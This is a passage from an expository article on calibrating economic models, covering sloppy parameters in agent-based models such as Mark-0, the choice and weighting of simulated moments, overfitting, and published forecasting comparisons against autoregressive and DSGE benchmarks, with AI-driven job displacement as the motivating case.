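The eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, point out that changing units can alter them, and that sloppiness is not the same as a failure of identification. Very uneven eigenvalues may still all be large enough for the available data to fix every parameter. Their unevenness shows how much more data the weakest direction needs than the strongest.

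### Mark-0 and its changes of regime

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues worked mainly with Mark-0, a simplified agent-based economy with 14 parameters. It simulates firms one by one but treats households as a single group. Firms hire workers when they sell out and dismiss some when they have unsold goods. They may borrow, but a firm goes bankrupt if its debt exceeds a set multiple of its expected sales.

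*Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013) introduced Mark-0, a model with no outside shocks, so any crisis in it comes from interactions between firms. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes four regimes. If firms cut production quickly and expand it slowly, the economy collapses into full unemployment. If they expand quickly enough, the outcome depends on credit. Generous credit leads to full employment, while under tight credit some unemployment persists because firms keep going bankrupt. In between, employment is high for long stretches, interrupted by spikes of unemployment.

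The team ran 20 random seeds for 30,000 steps each and discarded the first 10,000 steps. For runs starting from full employment, with all the model's outputs counted, they found two dominant eigenvalues, with the rest clustered near 10^−5 of the largest. Changing the output by the same amount would mean moving the parameters about 300 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Fixing the sloppiest direction as precisely as the stiffest would take about 10^5 times as much data, so if ten years of statistics were enough for the stiffest, fixing the sloppiest would take a million. These figures are rough because small eigenvalues take much longer simulations to measure, and the team warns that the true values may be more spread out than they appear.

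Moving along the stiff directions changed the model's regime abruptly. One fixed step along the stiffest direction from full employment led to persistent unemployment, and the same step from full unemployment led to recurring crises. A step of equal size along the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. The researchers also used the method to identify a key parameter for these transitions that earlier analysis by hand had missed, the share of their money that households spend.

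Data have the best chance of determining the parameter combinations that decide whether the simulated economy collapses, because these combinations also affect its output most. But close to a boundary between regimes, a small error in one of these stiff combinations can turn a forecast of full employment into one of mass unemployment. Bouchaud, who also worked on the 2021 study, therefore argues that modellers should map the regimes before they calibrate. He adds that Mark-0's rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally. They may describe how it becomes unstable, but firms and the central bank would behave differently after a collapse. The model's warning that a collapse is near therefore deserves more trust than its simulation of how deep and long the collapse would be.

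Equilibrium models have the same problem. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues analysed several standard ones, with 9 to 51 parameters, and all were sloppy. In those that economists had fitted to data, the parameter combinations that most affected the output mostly concerned outside shocks, such as how long they last, while the parameters describing households and firms had comparatively little effect. Replacing an agent-based model of automation with an equilibrium one would not, by itself, make its behavioural parameters easier to determine.

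### Good predictions from loosely known parameters

Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that a sloppy model can still predict well, so modellers should worry about the quality of their predictions rather than of their parameter values. Their main example is a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made tight predictions of how cells would behave after an intervention, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were tight because they depended almost entirely on the few stiff parameter combinations, which the data had fixed.

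The defence works only when the prediction depends on the same stiff directions as the data used in the fit. A standard approximation makes this precise:

variance of the prediction ≈ Σ g_i² / (N λ_i)

Here λ_i is the eigenvalue of direction *i*, g_i is the sensitivity of the prediction to a step in that direction, and N is the amount of data. If one direction's eigenvalue is 10^5 times smaller than another's, it adds about as much uncertainty as the other even when the prediction is 300 times less sensitive to it. A modeller can therefore ignore the sloppy directions only if the prediction is almost completely insensitive to them.

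When the labour market model is fitted only to 4% unemployment, some of its predictions are the same for every pair of rates that fits, and others are not. If AI permanently raised the job-loss rate by half and changed nothing else, unemployment would settle at 5.9% for every such pair, so the model predicts this figure well even though the data determine neither rate. After one month, however, unemployment would be 4.5% with the lower rates and 5.0% with the higher ones, and recovery from a single wave of layoffs would take more than twice as long with the lower rates. Predicting how long displaced workers stay unemployed therefore requires data on the speed of past recoveries or on the flows into and out of unemployment. Other parameters may have had no effect on any past data, in which case no amount of past data can determine them.

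Measuring parameters directly doesn't solve this problem unless the modeller measures nearly all of them. One prediction of the growth-factor model involved 24 parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues simulated measuring 23 of them precisely while knowing the last only to within a thousandfold range, and the prediction became useless. Leaving any one of about 18 of the 24 unmeasured had a similar effect. The pandemic forecast for Britain held up despite its guessed parameters because its result hardly depended on them, but the same guesses might have ruined a different forecast from the same model.

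Estimating every parameter precisely can also make a model worse. White and colleagues tested five experiments that another team had chosen, from more than 160,000 candidates, to determine all 48 parameters of a cell model to within 10%. They used a more detailed model of the same cells, with 70 parameters, as a stand-in for reality. Fitting the 48-parameter model to the new experiments gave accurate parameter values but poorer predictions than before, because the results depended on details that the simpler model left out. An economist who adds data from the pandemic years to estimate a labour-market model more precisely runs a similar risk, since lockdowns and furlough schemes affected employment in ways the model may not include.

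Parameters that the data only loosely determine are a bigger problem for explaining outcomes than for forecasting them. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating is not always understanding* that if a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, reproducing the data is little evidence that the mechanisms those parameters represent exist. A model of automation might forecast unemployment accurately and still be a poor guide to whether retraining would reduce it.

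Their suggested remedy is to compare models with different amounts of detail. For example, they compare a model of the cell cycle that has 13 free parameters with a reduced version that has three, in which a single measured response replaces part of the detailed chemistry. Both produce similar oscillations, but in the reduced version a much narrower range of the remaining rates fits the observed 40-minute rhythm. An economist could likewise replace several unmeasured rules about job search with one measured job-finding rate, but the simpler model could not predict what happens when people change how they search.

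### Checks a modeller can run

The most direct check, which Platt used to compare methods, is to simulate data with known parameter values and then estimate those values from the data. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026) describes such a test on a simulator of social networks. The true values of four parameters were 2.00, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65, and the estimates were 2.29, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.64. The fourth estimate was close to the true value, but its standard deviation was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the second, so one close estimate is weak evidence that the data determine a parameter well. The researchers noticed that this test used richer statistics than they would use in practice, so they tested the practical version separately. In that test, one parameter's ranges contained the true value only 85% to 88% of the time, less often than the ranges for most other parameters.

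A model can fit artificial data well even when calibration doesn't recover the parameters that generated the data. In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), a study of climate models, the parameter sets that best matched the artificial observations were scattered widely, and most of their values were far from the true ones. Adding data on the full changes over time and altitude did not help. If a model's parameters can't be recovered from data it generated, they can't be recovered from real data either.

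Profiling the fit shows which parameters the data do not determine. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, re-estimates all the others each time, and plots the best fit. A parameter with a sharp peak is well determined, while a flat profile means that many values fit about equally well. In *Parameter Identifiability of RNA Dynamics in PDE Transport Models* (2025), a study of how molecules move inside cells, two parameters had sharply peaked profiles and two had flat ones. The researchers then fixed the two well-determined parameters together to check that the data also determined them jointly.

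Re-estimating the other parameters is essential. With 4% unemployment as the only target, doubling *s* to 0.02 while holding *f* at 0.24 raises unemployment to 7.7%, which makes *s* look well determined. If the modeller re-estimates *f*, it moves to 0.48, the fit is perfect again, and the profile of *s* is flat. Adding the job-finding survey as a second target, with the standard errors used earlier (0.2 points for unemployment and 2 points for job finding), raises the best J at *s* = 0.02 to about 74, far above the 3.84 that marks the edge of a 95% range for one parameter. That range for *s* is now roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

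Varying one parameter at a time can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a combination of changes look harmless. Doubling *s* or halving *f* raises unemployment from 4% to 7.7%, but doing both raises it to 14.3%. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) tested a large agent-based economy one parameter at a time. It found strong effects from credit and structural parameters, but weak effects from the parameters that govern switching between ways of forming expectations. Testing one at a time can't rule out that the weak parameters matter in combination.

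The Hessian covers all combinations of small changes at once, and computing it for Mark-0 took about 45 minutes on a desktop processor. Some models pass these checks. In *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026), the profiles showed no competing minima or flat directions, and the largest eigenvalue was only about 100 times the smallest. However, searches that move in small steps can miss whole regimes. When Naumann-Woleske and colleagues followed the stiff directions through all 14 parameters of Mark-0, one search never reached the full-employment regime and another never left the regime of persistent unemployment. They suggest combining such searches with runs at parameter values scattered over the whole permitted range.

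## Choosing which statistics the model must match

Whether the data determine a parameter depends on which statistics the modeller chooses to match. Economic models are never exactly right, so matching different statistics can lead to different parameter values and different conclusions. If a model were exactly right, any informative set of statistics would lead to roughly the same values, and the choice would affect only their precision.

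Suppose half of the unemployed find work at a rate of 44% a month and the other half at only 4%, perhaps because their skills are out of date. On average 24% find work each month, and 41% have been out of work for more than six months. The two-parameter model treats all unemployed people as alike, so its estimate of the job-finding rate *f* depends on which of these statistics it must match. Fitting it to 4% unemployment and the average job-finding rate gives *f* = 0.24, which means that half of any excess unemployment disappears in 2.4 months. Fitting it to 4% unemployment and the 41% share gives *f* = 0.14, and half disappears in 4.4 months. Both versions match their targets perfectly, but neither estimate need apply to workers displaced by AI. Half of those workers will have jobs within about five weeks if they resemble the quick group, but it will take 17 months if they resemble the slow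 group.

Platt calls the selection of moments entirely arbitrary and warns that any one set captures only some properties of the data. Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, reply that a single number can't capture complex patterns, so the freedom to use many moments isn't a weakness in itself. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* gives the usual criteria, which are that a moment should respond to the parameters of interest and vary little from sample to sample. The 41% share meets both but still misleads the colleague, because neither criterion requires that the model be able to reproduce the moment.

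### More information, more exposure to the model's errors

Gallant and Tauchen (1996), as summarised by Schwartz and Kirstein, proposed a systematic way to find informative moments. The modeller first fits an auxiliary model, a purely statistical description of the data. The moments are this model's scores, the slopes of its log-likelihood with respect to each coefficient. The scores average zero on the real data, so the modeller looks for parameter values of the economic model that make them average close to zero on simulated data too. The aim is to lose as little information as possible compared with using the full likelihood.

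The labour market shows how well this can work. In the two-parameter model, unemployment follows

u(this month) = s + (1 − s − f) × u(last month)

so an auxiliary model that predicts unemployment from its previous value recovers both parameters. With the usual rates, the intercept is 0.01 and the slope 0.75.

But suppose that real recessions drag on because demand stays weak, and that the slope in the data is 0.95. With average unemployment at 4%, the procedure then returns *s* = 0.002 and *f* = 0.048. Unemployed workers in the simulation find work at a fifth of the rate in the household survey, because the model contains no demand and can produce a slow recovery only through slow hiring. The auxiliary model describes the data correctly, but matching the slope makes the estimates worse because the slope reflects weak demand, which the economic model leaves out. A modeller who cares about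 re-employment would do better to match the survey and accept a poor fit to the length of recessions. Zila and Kukacka (2023), in *Moment set selection for the SMM using simple machine learning*, add that Gallant and Tauchen's approach largely replaces the problem of choosing statistics with that of choosing an auxiliary model, which is also bound to be wrong in some way.

### Weights

When a model can't match all its target statistics, the weights on them determine which ones it misses. For example, the targets might be 4% unemployment, the 24% job-finding rate and the 41% long-term share. If the job-finding rate and the long-term share both have a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best estimate of *f* is about 15%. If the long-term share's standard error is 10 points instead, the estimate is about 23%.

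The smallest mismatch J is about 22 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. With three moments and two parameters, a correct model would produce a J above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the standard test of overidentifying restrictions rejects the model in both cases. The test needs more moments than parameters, because otherwise even a wrong model can usually match every moment.

The weights come from the sampling error of the moments, which is hard to measure when history has happened only once. Franke and Westerhoff's solution, which both Zila and Kukacka and Pruna, Polukarov and Jennings (2016), in *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing*, describe, is to make artificial histories out of the real one. For daily share prices they proceeded as follows:

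1. Cut the series into blocks of 250 days, or of 750 days for moments that relate days far apart.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repetition, and join them into a new series as long as the original.
3. Compute the moments of the new series, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Compute how the moments vary and move together across the artificial histories, and invert that covariance matrix to get W.

The joints between blocks distort the correlations between days, because the first day of one block follows a day from an unrelated year. Among pairs of days 100 apart, 40% straddle a joint if blocks last 250 days, and 13% if they last 750. Franke and Westerhoff later replaced the blocks with single days, each drawn together with the earlier days that its correlations require, so every pair is the correct number of days apart in the original data. Pruna and colleagues used this version with nine moments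 and 5,000 artificial histories.

Optimal weights, which account for the moments' variances and correlations, improve the estimates when the model is right. Zila and Kukacka fitted a stock-market model to data it had generated, and equal weights roughly doubled the errors for their selected moment sets. Using each moment's variance but ignoring the correlations was also much worse. The case for optimal weights is weaker with real data. Estimating them precisely requires a long series, and Zila and Kukacka cite earlier work in which supposedly optimal weights biased the estimates in small samples. Optimal weights also favour precisely measured moments, whether or not they are relevant. A national survey measures average unemployment far more precisely than anyone has measured the recovery of workers whose occupation disappeared, so the standard weights favour the average even in a study of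 AI. Franke (2009) argued in *Applying the method of simulated moments* that it can make sense to abandon the optimal weights and judge each moment by its own t-statistic, the gap between model and data measured in standard errors.

### How far each moment moves the answer

Readers who distrust one of the moments will want to know how much it matters. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, give a formula:

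Λ = −(G'WG)⁻¹ G'W

G is the table of derivatives of the gaps, m_data − m_sim(θ), with respect to the parameters, with one row for each moment and one column for each parameter. Each entry of Λ gives the change in one estimated parameter when one moment changes by one unit. When the errors in the moments are small, multiplying Λ by them gives the resulting errors in the parameters.

In the labour market with unemployment and the job-finding rate as targets, the row of Λ for *s* is (0.26, 0.04). If the true unemployment rate is 4% but the modeller uses 4.5%, perhaps because the figure includes people who have stopped looking for work, the estimate of *s* rises by 0.26 × 0.005 = 0.0013, which is 13% of its value of 0.01. Solving the model exactly with *f* = 0.24 gives *s* = 0.0113, also 13% higher. Overstating the job-finding rate by one percentage point raises the estimate of *s* by about 4%.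 Readers can use these figures to correct for a disputed number without running the model.

For an agent-based model, the modeller can estimate G by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the simulation with the same random seeds. The result holds only near the estimate. When Schwartz and Kirstein varied the parameters of two stock-market models over wide ranges, nearly all the moments responded non-linearly, so derivatives at one point were a poor guide to the response further away.

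### Moments that settle slowly

A simulated moment is an average, so the modeller has to know how long a run must be before that average becomes stable. A model is ergodic with respect to a statistic if the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. Schwartz and Kirstein checked how soon the two averages agree in two models that researchers often use for testing. In the model of Alfarano, Lux and Wagner, which has three unknown parameters, traders make one another optimistic or pessimistic. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, which has seven, traders switch between betting that a price will return to its underlying value and betting that its latest movement will continue.

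The researchers computed 18 moments in runs of 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million days, with 5,000 repetitions. All the moments became more stable as the runs grew, but the researchers describe the convergence times for most of them as infeasibly long. In the Franke and Westerhoff model, the correlation between the sizes of price movements 100 days apart averaged 0.064 in runs of 10,000 days and 0.070 in runs of a million. Ten thousand trading days are about 40 years, and collecting the same number of monthly labour-market observations would take more than 800 years.

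Running many short simulations reduces the noise but not this bias. With 400,000 simulated days for each candidate, ten runs of 40,000 days fitted nearly as well as one long run and took a third of the computing time. Forty runs of 10,000 days roughly doubled J in both models. Twenty runs of 40,000 days gave the lowest J of all but did not improve every parameter estimate. The strength with which trend-followers react to price changes was estimated at 1.83, compared with 1.80 from the single long run and a true value of 1.5.

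Zila and Kukacka applied two statistical tests to the same two models and found strong support for ergodicity. The models could still converge slowly, since a long-run average can exist and take centuries to reach. They also simulated series as long as their artificial data. This is a sensible rule for labour-market models, because short-sample bias then affects both the simulated and the observed statistics and largely cancels when they are compared.

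The spread of AI raises a different difficulty because it happens only once. Grazzini and Richiardi (2014) show that simulated moments can give consistent estimates for an ergodic model during an adjustment phase as well as in long-run equilibrium. A modeller could compare unemployment in the third year of adoption across many simulated economies with actual unemployment in that year. But the real third year is observed only once, which leaves a wide margin of error however many economies the modeller simulates.

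### Automated and learned statistics

Zila and Kukacka tried to automate the choice of moments. They generated data from a model with known parameter values and began with 22 candidate moments. Their program removed each moment in turn, re-estimated the parameters, and permanently dropped the one whose absence reduced accuracy least. It then repeated this with the remaining moments. A second version started with no moments and added the most useful one each time. Testing every possible combination would have meant 4.2 million sets instead of 253, but one full selection for the Franke and Westerhoff model still took 133 hours on 48 processor cores.

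With the nine moments that Franke and Westerhoff had picked by hand, the typical error was 57% of a parameter's true value. The best automatically selected set, with eleven moments, reduced the error to 36%, and economists can still read and dispute the moments in it. Surprisingly, none of the smallest adequate sets included the correlation between one day's return and the next, although all three hand-picked sets from earlier papers did. Schwartz and Kirstein independently found that moment sets without this correlation recovered the true parameters better, probably because its true value is close to zero and its movements are mostly noise.

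The procedure favours moments that would be informative if the model were true, but it doesn't penalise moments that the model gets wrong. This mattered when Zila and Kukacka fitted the model to the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2022. The model failed the overidentification test with both hand-picked sets, narrowly with nine moments and decisively with fifteen. It also failed decisively with an automatically selected set of 18, which had done almost as well as the set of eleven on artificial data. It passed comfortably with the set of eleven. The parameter for how strongly mispricing draws traders back to underlying values was estimated at 28.6 with the fifteen hand-picked moments (95% interval 24.8 to 32.6) and 13.3 with the set of eleven (10.2 to 19.2). The intervals don't overlap, although the model and the data are the same.

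Researchers can also avoid choosing moments, as Platt did with the network that predicts each value from the ones before it. Others train a network to compress each simulated series into a few numbers that best predict the parameters, as Lopes Alves and colleagues did with their labour-market model. Learned statistics can pick up patterns that nobody thought to list, but a reader can't inspect them and object that one reflects a recession the model doesn't contain. A partial remedy is to alter the input, for example by adding half a percentage point to every month's unemployment rate, and record how the estimates change. This yields something like a row of Λ for a network, but it covers only the alterations someone thinks to try.

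### Matching responses to shocks

Averages mix the effects of everything that happened in a period. An alternative is to match how the economy responded to one identifiable event. Liu, Plagborg-Møller and Tan (2026), in *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models*, do this for equilibrium models whose households differ in income and wealth, which are not agent-based. They estimate only the household part. In their example, households care about the rest of the economy only through three things, after-tax earnings and the returns on two kinds of savings. The procedure has four steps:

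1. Collect identified shocks, such as surprise interest-rate decisions, that are unrelated to the earlier state of the economy.
2. Estimate from the data how earnings, returns and household spending moved after the shocks.
3. For each candidate set of parameter values, compute how the model's households would change their spending if earnings and returns moved in that way.
4. Keep the values whose computed response comes closest to the observed one.

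The observed path of earnings and returns already reflects the influence of firms, banks and the central bank, so the researchers don't have to model them, and a mistake about banks can't distort the household estimates. In tests on simulated data covering 120 quarters, the errors were modest and the confidence intervals accurate. The method still needs a correct model of households, which the researchers can test. It also assumes rational expectations and responses small enough to treat as linear. The method can't answer questions about the whole economy. Liu and colleagues suggest using the estimates as a benchmark for full models.

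For agent-based models, an economist could replace step 3 with simulation. The program would run the workers' part of the model twice with the same random seeds, once under normal conditions and once with the observed changes in vacancies and wages added. It would then average the difference between the runs over many seeds. This method wouldn't require linear responses. It also wouldn't require rational expectations if workers follow rules based only on the past, though such workers wouldn't react to an announced change before it happened.

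The harder requirement is that only a few aggregate quantities cross the boundary around the modelled part of the economy. In Lengnick's model, each household buys from seven particular firms, so national averages don't describe the conditions it faces. A model of automation would have to keep workers, their occupations and the vacancies they compete for inside the boundary, and take total demand from outside. The modeller would also need to know who was working where when the shock hit, because the response depends on it.

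### Past automation as a target

For AI, the best shocks would be earlier episodes in which machines or sudden closures took work away. Industrial robots are the closest example. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American local labour markets, using robot adoption in Europe to isolate the part of American adoption that local conditions didn't cause. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. A modeller could simulate many local areas with different industries, run the same comparison on the output, and use the estimate as a moment the model must match. But comparisons between areas miss whatever affects all areas equally, such as cheaper goods, so turning them into a national figure takes further assumptions. Another limitation is that robots replaced mainly manual factory work, over decades.

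Office computing affected the kind of work AI now does, and records of clerical workers moving between occupations could supply useful moments. But it fails the condition that Liu and colleagues set for shocks, because firms chose when to buy computers, partly in response to their own circumstances, and the change coincided with rising education and growing trade. It also happened slowly enough for many occupations to shrink through retirement, so it offers little evidence about sudden displacement.

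The lockdowns of 2020 were sudden, and nothing in the labour market caused them. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April, then fell to about 7% by October. A two-parameter model fitted to that recovery would remove half of any excess unemployment in about three and a half months. But most of those who lost jobs in April were on temporary layoff and went back to jobs that still existed, which workers replaced by machines could not do. The lockdowns are still useful for modelling how losses spread between industries, as in the British forecast.

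### Publishing the list before fitting

Because so much depends on the moments, modellers should publish them, along with their weights and the years of data they come from, before fitting the model to real data. Twenty-two candidates allow 705,432 sets of eleven, and the overidentification test's 5% error rate holds only if nobody searched among them for one that passes. Zila and Kukacka reported all six of their sets. The model passed with the set of eleven and failed with three others, which readers would not know if the paper had reported only the set that passed.

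Modellers must experiment to learn which moments are informative, but they can do this on artificial data, as Schwartz and Kirstein did, before committing to a list. A more serious problem is that economists already know the history they are fitting, so a list published today can still be biased towards facts that the model happens to reproduce. Publishing Λ as well would help, since readers could then work out roughly how much an error in any one moment would change the estimates. The commitment fully constrains modellers only for figures that statisticians haven't yet released, such as next year's flows of workers out of customer-service jobs.

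## Overfitting, and tests on data the model has not seen

A modeller who matches past data closely may be matching accidents, such as a strike that cut output in one quarter. Economists call this overfitting. The accidents won't recur, so the model does worse on new data than its fit to the old data suggests. Modellers can overfit by adjusting too many parameters to too few observations, or by rewriting the agents' rules until the output looks right.

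Linear regression shows how much the number of parameters matters, because the arithmetic is exact there. If the noise in the data has variance σ², and a regression fits K coefficients to N observations, then on average

squared error on the fitted data = σ²(1 − K/N)

squared error on new data of the same kind = σ²(1 + K/N)

With 100 quarters of data and 20 coefficients, the error is 0.8σ² on the data used to fit the model and 1.2σ² on new data, which is 50% larger. With 40 coefficients, the error on new data is more than twice the error on the fitted data.

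Quarterly statistics are scarce. The five series that Wiese and colleagues used for calibration cover 93 quarters each, or 465 numbers in all. These hold less information than 465 independent numbers would, because consumption is a large part of GDP and the two move together. But an agent-based model with 50 parameters may overfit less than a regression with 50 coefficients, because changing the parameters along sloppy directions hardly affects the output and so can't help the model fit noise.

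Counting parameters misses the rules that a modeller tried and dropped. In *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) set up an existing agent-based model for Italy and changed its rules one at a time. In one variant, firms and households predicted growth from past growth rates instead of from the past level of output. The error in forecasting GDP fell by 29% one quarter ahead, so a modeller who cared only about the next quarter would have kept the change, but the error three years ahead rose by 52%.

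The team tried eight variants on five variables at five horizons, which makes 200 comparisons with the original model. Chance alone would make about ten look significant at the 5% level. About thirty were significant, including some where the variant did worse, so the rules do make a difference. But if the team had adopted the best variant and quoted its errors for the same years, those errors would no longer have been a test on unseen data.

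### The wilderness objection

In 1980 the economist Christopher Sims warned that economists who give up the assumption of full rationality face a "wilderness". A person with given goals and information has one best choice but countless ways to fall short of it, and the modeller has to choose among these. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes the criticism that follows, which is that an agent-based model has so many parameters that it can match any pattern in the data. Equilibrium modellers have some of the same freedom, since they choose which outside shocks hit their economies and how long those shocks last.

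Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini reply to the objection in their survey *Macroeconomic Policy in DSGE and Agent-Based Models Redux* (2017). They argue that modellers can limit their freedom by basing the rules on evidence about how real people and firms decide, and by requiring a single set of parameter values to reproduce many stylised facts at once, about individual firms as well as the whole economy.

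The second demand is a stronger test when fewer wrong models would meet it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the right mechanism, and that right models always reproduce a certain fact. If 90% of wrong models also reproduce it, a success raises the chance to only 11%. Reproducing ten such facts would raise it to 24%, provided they were independent. If only 10% of wrong models reproduced the fact, a single success would raise the chance to 53%.

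Most stylised facts about business cycles are easy to reproduce, and they aren't independent. In almost any model where laid-off workers spend less and firms then hire less, output, consumption and employment fall together, which accounts for several facts at once. Most of the models that Wiese and colleagues compared reproduce the usual facts, although some have no central bank or government and only a few have a housing market. Wiese and colleagues conjecture that their own model and the Austrian one they built on would also "easily" reproduce most of these facts, though neither team set out to check. Passing a test is very weak evidence for a model if modellers can be that sure of the result beforehand.

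Fagiolo and Roventini's other point, about evidence for the rules themselves, is stronger. A survey of how shops set prices can contradict a model's pricing rule regardless of how the simulated economy behaves.

### How a forecasting test works

Poledna and colleagues tried to get out of the wilderness by giving everyone in their model the same simple way of predicting the economy, and then by testing the model's forecasts. Their simulated Austria has one agent for each real person and firm, nearly nine million people in all. Firms and households predict output and inflation with a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

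next value = a + b × latest value + random error

Each quarter the modellers re-estimate *a* and *b* from the whole history so far. They don't tune any other parameters to improve the forecasts.

The test proceeds as follows:

1. Set the parameters and the starting state of the economy from data for one quarter, beginning with the first quarter of 2010.
2. Run the model 500 times for up to twelve quarters and average the runs.
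3. Make forecasts for the same quarters with simpler benchmark models.
4. Move the start forward by one quarter and repeat, for 39 starting points up to the third quarter of 2019.
5. At each horizon, square the errors, average them and take the square root. This is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. Errors of 1% and 3%, for example, give an RMSE of 2.2%.

Their benchmarks included an AR(1) for each variable; a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them; and a DSGE model, the kind of equilibrium model central banks use. They concluded that the agent-based model could compete with all of these benchmarks.

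The forecasts used some information from the period they were tested on. Poledna and colleagues set tax rates and each industry's mix of inputs to their averages for the calendar year, so a forecast that starts in the first quarter of 2010 uses data from the rest of that year. These ratios change slowly, so the advantage is probably small.

### Austria and Italy

Di Domenico and colleagues, who did not build the original model, repeated the Austrian test and got errors very close to the published ones. The GDP forecast errors were 0.59% for the AR(1) and about 0.54% for the agent-based model one quarter ahead, and 2.89% and about 2.97% three years ahead. Across 25 comparisons between the full-size model and the AR(1), the only statistically significant difference was for inflation a year ahead, where the agent-based model was 4% worse.

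Even large differences were not statistically significant. The model's error in forecasting government consumption three years ahead was 31% smaller than the AR(1)'s, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). Three-year forecasts made in neighbouring quarters cover mostly the same years, and 2010 to 2019 contains only about three separate three-year periods. A large gain at a long horizon may therefore reflect only one or two episodes.

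Italy was harder to forecast because its economy went through the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013, which the model did not predict. The model's forecasts quickly settled on much the same growth path from every starting quarter, in booms and recessions alike, which the team attributes to expectations based on all the data since 1996. One quarter ahead, the model's error was significantly larger than the AR(1)'s, by 39% for GDP and 45% for household consumption. Its errors on government consumption were about 30% smaller than the AR(1)'s at every horizon. Three years ahead, its GDP error was also 15% smaller, but that difference was not significant.

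The choice of benchmark can change how well an agent-based model appears to forecast. Di Domenico and colleagues also used an ARMA, a more flexible statistical model, whose form they selected by the standard procedure. Its error in forecasting GDP one quarter ahead was 0.50%, worse than the plain AR(1)'s 0.37%. The agent-based model's error of about 0.51% is close to the ARMA's but larger than the AR(1)'s.

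They then changed the number of agents. The smallest Austrian version had about ninety simulated people, one for every 100,000 real ones, and the largest had one for every real person. One quarter ahead, the smallest beat the AR(1) on GDP by 9% and the largest by 8%. Population size made no consistent difference at other horizons either. The team attributes this to the agents being too alike. All of them predict growth and inflation in the same way, all firms in an industry produce in the same way, and buyers can keep searching until they find a seller. The model's forecasts are respectable, but most of their accuracy seems to come from the autoregressions inside it, and hardly any from interactions among millions of agents. The Austrian result is therefore weaker evidence for agent-based modelling in particular than it looks.

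### Canada, and a test on 38 countries

Cars Hommes, Poledna and colleagues adapted the Austrian model into CANVAS for the Bank of Canada. In CANVAS, firms adjust their own prices and output when demand for their goods is too high or too low. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model* (Poledna and Kaniovski, 2026) compares CANVAS's results for 2010 to 2019 with those of a VAR and ToTEM III, the Bank's main DSGE model.

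CANVAS matched the VAR on GDP one quarter ahead, and its error was 17% smaller after one year and 33% smaller after three. It also forecast investment and imports better than the VAR, but its errors on household consumption were 52% larger one quarter ahead and 68% larger after two quarters. ToTEM III's GDP errors were 73% larger than the VAR's a year ahead, but it forecast inflation better than CANVAS at every horizon.

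Wiese and colleagues, who estimated some of their parameters with neural networks, ran the widest test. They compared their model with an AR(1) and with the earlier Austrian-type model across 38 countries and 20 starting quarters, from 2013 to 2017. The earlier model roughly matched the AR(1) on inflation and government consumption, did 3% to 12% worse on GDP, and did about 30% better on investment. The new model's errors were 35% to 73% smaller than the AR(1)'s for every variable at every horizon.

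These gains are far larger than in the other studies, perhaps partly because of how the team scored the forecasts. Poledna and colleagues averaged hundreds of runs before measuring the error. Wiese and colleagues measured the error of each of 1,000 runs and took the median, and did the same for the AR(1). The second method favors a model whose runs vary little. Suppose a model's average forecast is off by 1%, and its runs scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1%. A typical run then misses by about 1.4%. Another model with the same average forecast but half the scatter would miss by about 1.1%, which is a fifth less.

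The team also chose to estimate the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts the most. Unless it based that choice only on data from before 2013, the model contains some information from the test period.

Another comparison in the same study gave a more modest result. For each country and starting quarter, Wiese and colleagues estimated a Bayes factor, which is the probability one model gave to the data that followed, divided by the probability the other gave. The factor averages over the parameter values the modeller considered plausible beforehand, so it penalises parameters that add flexibility without improving predictions. About 65% of these factors favoured the new model over the older one, compared with the 50% expected if the models were equally good. The team thinks the range of parameter values it assumed put its own model at a disadvantage in this comparison.

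Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025), whose software package *BeforeIT.jl* makes the Austrian model freely available, tested a version in which expectations follow growth rates. They forecast a year ahead for many EU countries between 2010 and 2019. The agent-based model did notably better than an autoregression on investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression tended to do better on GDP and inflation in many economies. This fits what Wiese and colleagues found for the older model.

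The table shows how much each agent-based model's error differs from its benchmark's, as a percentage of the benchmark's error. A plus sign means the agent-based model was more accurate. The benchmark is a VAR for Canada and an AR(1) elsewhere, and the Italian figures come from a version with one agent per thousand people.

| Model and source | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 1 year | GDP, 3 years | Consumption, 1 quarter | Consumption, 1 year | Consumption, 3 years |
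|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria (Di Domenico and colleagues) | +8 | +2 | −3 | −8 | +5 | +20 |
| Italy (Di Domenico and colleagues) | −39 | −5 | +15 | −45 | −9 | +15 |
| Canada (Poledna and Kaniovski) | +1 | +17 | +33 | −52 | −25 | +32 |
| 38 countries, Austrian-type model (Wiese and colleagues) | −3 | −9 | −10 | −12 | −19 | −22 |
| 38 countries, new model (Wiese and colleagues) | +41 | +43 | +62 | +60 | +38 | +44 |

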